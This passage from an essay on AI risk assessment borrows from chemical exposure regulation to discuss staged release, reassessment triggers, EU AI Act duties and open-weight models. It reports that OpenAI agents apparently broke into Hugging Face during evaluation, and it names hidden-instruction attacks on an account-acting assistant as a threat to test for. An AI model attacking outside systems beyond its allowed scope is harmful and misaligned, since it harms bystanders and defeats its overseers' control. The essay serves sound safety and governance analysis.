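One of his examples is di-butyl phthalate, from a family of chemicals used in plastics and cosmetics. An earlier assessment estimated exposure from industry-supplied use data and expert judgement. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention measured chemicals in people's bodies, the high-end levels were an order of magnitude above that estimate. Another is a group of flame retardants, which assessors assumed would stay in furniture and computer cases because they hardly evaporate or dissolve in water. Measurements around the world later showed rapidly rising levels in people.

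Denison chose cases that support his argument, so they don't show how often exposure estimates are too low, and many screening estimates are far too high. But the estimates in his cases were low for identifiable reasons. The phthalate estimate relied on the industry's own description of use, and the flame retardant assessors ruled out a route of exposure that turned out to be real. Using a high default value or a wide range for each input doesn't correct for a route the assessment leaves out.

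Denison also notes that industry holds most exposure data and has an interest in showing that exposure is low, and that even manufacturers often don't know how their customers use a chemical. Both points apply to AI companies. He concludes that evidence of exposure should be enough to make a chemical a priority, but missing evidence should never be enough to drop it. For AI, this is a good rule for severe hazards but would be wasteful for minor ones, where a developer can release the system, count the failures and correct them.

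### Releasing in stages

A developer can also admit users in stages, as Zanotti and colleagues suggest. Problems are easier to notice and stop in a small trial. A larger trial is closer to real use but exposes more people to whatever goes wrong.

Suppose the assistant, which has 10 million weekly users, will soon be able to send email, change bookings and pay bills through outside accounts. The developer will accept at most one serious unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks. It starts with 10,000 users, who each give the assistant five account tasks a week.

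The partial release handles 50,000 tasks a week. If the true rate of serious failures is one in 10,000, ten times the limit, the developer can expect five in the first week, compared with 5,000 in a full release.

Showing that the rate is within the limit takes longer. By the rule of three, the developer needs 300,000 tasks without a failure, which would take six weeks. Even an assistant that fails once in 200,000 tasks, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. If the developer allowed up to three failures, the trial would need about 775,000 tasks, or nearly 16 weeks, and the same assistant would still pass less than half the time. Admitting more users after a few good weeks would produce the data faster but expose more people to the risk.

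The first users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic found that 44 per cent of its newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38 per cent for people who had joined a year earlier. Criminals may wait until the feature has enough users to be worth attacking. A good result from the first stage is therefore decent evidence about ordinary mistakes but poor evidence about attacks, which need their own test. While the evidence is weak, the developer can limit damage by capping payments at, say, $50 and asking users to confirm each one.

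### Triggers for an assistant that can act on accounts

Staged release works only if the developer knows what would make it stop or test again. A *reassessment trigger* is a change, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to do so. The developer of the assistant might choose these:

| Trigger | Level | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of action | Any, such as adding payments to email | New assessment before launch |
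| Model update | Any change to how the model uses tools | Repeat the account tests before launch |
| Use outside the exposure scenario | More than 2% of tasks over 28 days | Assess that use within a month or block it |
| Serious unauthorised actions | Three in a week during the first stage | Suspend the feature and investigate |
| New attack | One credible report that outsiders can control the assistant | Restrict the affected tool at once and test again |
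| Age of the assessment | Six months | Repeat it even if nothing else has changed |

The new ability sets off the first trigger before anyone has used it. The old failure rate, one in a million messages, covered only bad replies, so it does not predict how often the assistant will make wrong payments. The developer has to rewrite the exposure scenario to include people who receive the assistant's emails and criminals who send it messages with hidden instructions. The developer can then test the assistant on simulated accounts, with skilled testers writing some of the incoming messages.

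During the first stage, an assistant exactly at the limit would cause one serious failure every two weeks on average. It would have a 1.4 per cent chance of causing three or more in any week, so an alarm set at three would rarely be false. An assistant with ten times the permitted failure rate would have an 88 per cent chance of triggering it. The threshold has to change as the feature grows. With 10 million users and 50 million tasks a week, an assistant at the limit would cause 500 failures a week, so the developer also needs a limit on total failures before expanding.

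The 28-day period for new uses avoids alarms over routine changes in use. In Anthropic's data, personal use rises from about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, so a trigger that compared Saturday with Tuesday would go off every week. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Waiting 28 days would be reckless for serious failures, so the developer should count those every day.

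A trigger that goes off needlessly costs money and takes away a feature users may depend on. Triggers also detect only what somebody decided to measure. The six-month limit partly guards against that by forcing a fresh look at the list. Someone also needs the authority to suspend the feature without first winning an argument about revenue.

### Exposure before release

A scenario that begins on the release date misses harm that occurs during evaluation, as the break-in at Hugging Face did in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

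No customer had asked for the attack, and Hugging Face was a bystander, so an assessment that counted only customers' use would have put exposure at zero. A developer should therefore start the assessment when a model can first act on anything outside its test environment, and include training, evaluations and employees' use. The scenario should include the test environment's isolation as a safeguard, and the developer has to test whether it holds.

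Use inside AI companies is also growing quickly. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). The number of tasks may have risen less if each task now uses more computing power. In September, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code. A fault in a model that employees use this heavily could do a lot of damage before the model's public release.

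### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Throughout a high-risk system's life, its provider must manage the risks from both use for its intended purpose and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the Act defines as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A substantial modification generally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that gives someone else's general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, much as a business that departs from a REACH exposure scenario has to do its own assessment.

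These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments of 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to areas such as public health and safety. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts wrote its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under this chapter, testers assessing misuse should match the effort and skill that realistic misusers could bring, and the tools the model will have in use.

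The chapter also sets triggers similar to those on the assistant's list. Companies commit to light checks at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. They must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because the model has gained tools, people use it very differently, or a serious incident has occurred. A company that makes the change itself must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update every six months. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies must report serious incidents involving critical infrastructure within two days.

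A company can skip some work, such as outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has passed a full assessment. Similar benchmark scores are not enough. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause a systemic risk, and know of no difference in the model's tools or safeguards that would increase the risk. The assistant would probably lose this exemption when it gained access to bank accounts, even if its underlying model had not changed.

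That is a sensible rule, though the company is the first to judge what counts as a material difference. The code also covers only systemic risks. If the assistant made a few hundred wrong payments a week, its victims would probably have to rely on consumer and banking law.

### Weights that cannot be withdrawn

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options, because the developer no longer controls the copies or sees how people use them. It can't return to an earlier stage of release, and a trigger does little good if the developer can no longer change the model. Even a ban would only partly work. Zanotti and colleagues cite asbestos as a hazard that several countries removed from the market, but banning sales does not remove the fibres already in buildings.

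Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds a cheap way to make a certain model seriously dangerous. The chance that this happens within five years is 41 per cent, whether or not the weights are public. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, misusers can use the method until the developer blocks it, say for two weeks. If the weights are public, they can use it for as long as copies exist.

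For deciding whether to release an open-weight model, a worst-case test with an extra margin for methods that nobody has invented yet is a better basis than an average over expected users, because the developer cannot correct the average later if it proves wrong. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss before its release is an example of a worst-case test. For minor harms such as wrong opening times, an average may still be enough, but the developer would have to estimate it from surveys or other companies' data.

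Supporters of open weights can reply that old models matter less every year. The uplift from a five-year-old model does shrink towards zero if attackers can get better help from newer models that are open or have weak safeguards. But the argument fails if the best models stay behind strong restrictions, because the old open model may then remain the best one an attacker can get.

A developer can also run the model on its own computers for six months and publish the weights afterwards. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, but the developer would learn how people use the model while it can still make changes. The trial would not show what the model could do after retraining, so the developer would still need a worst-case test before publishing.
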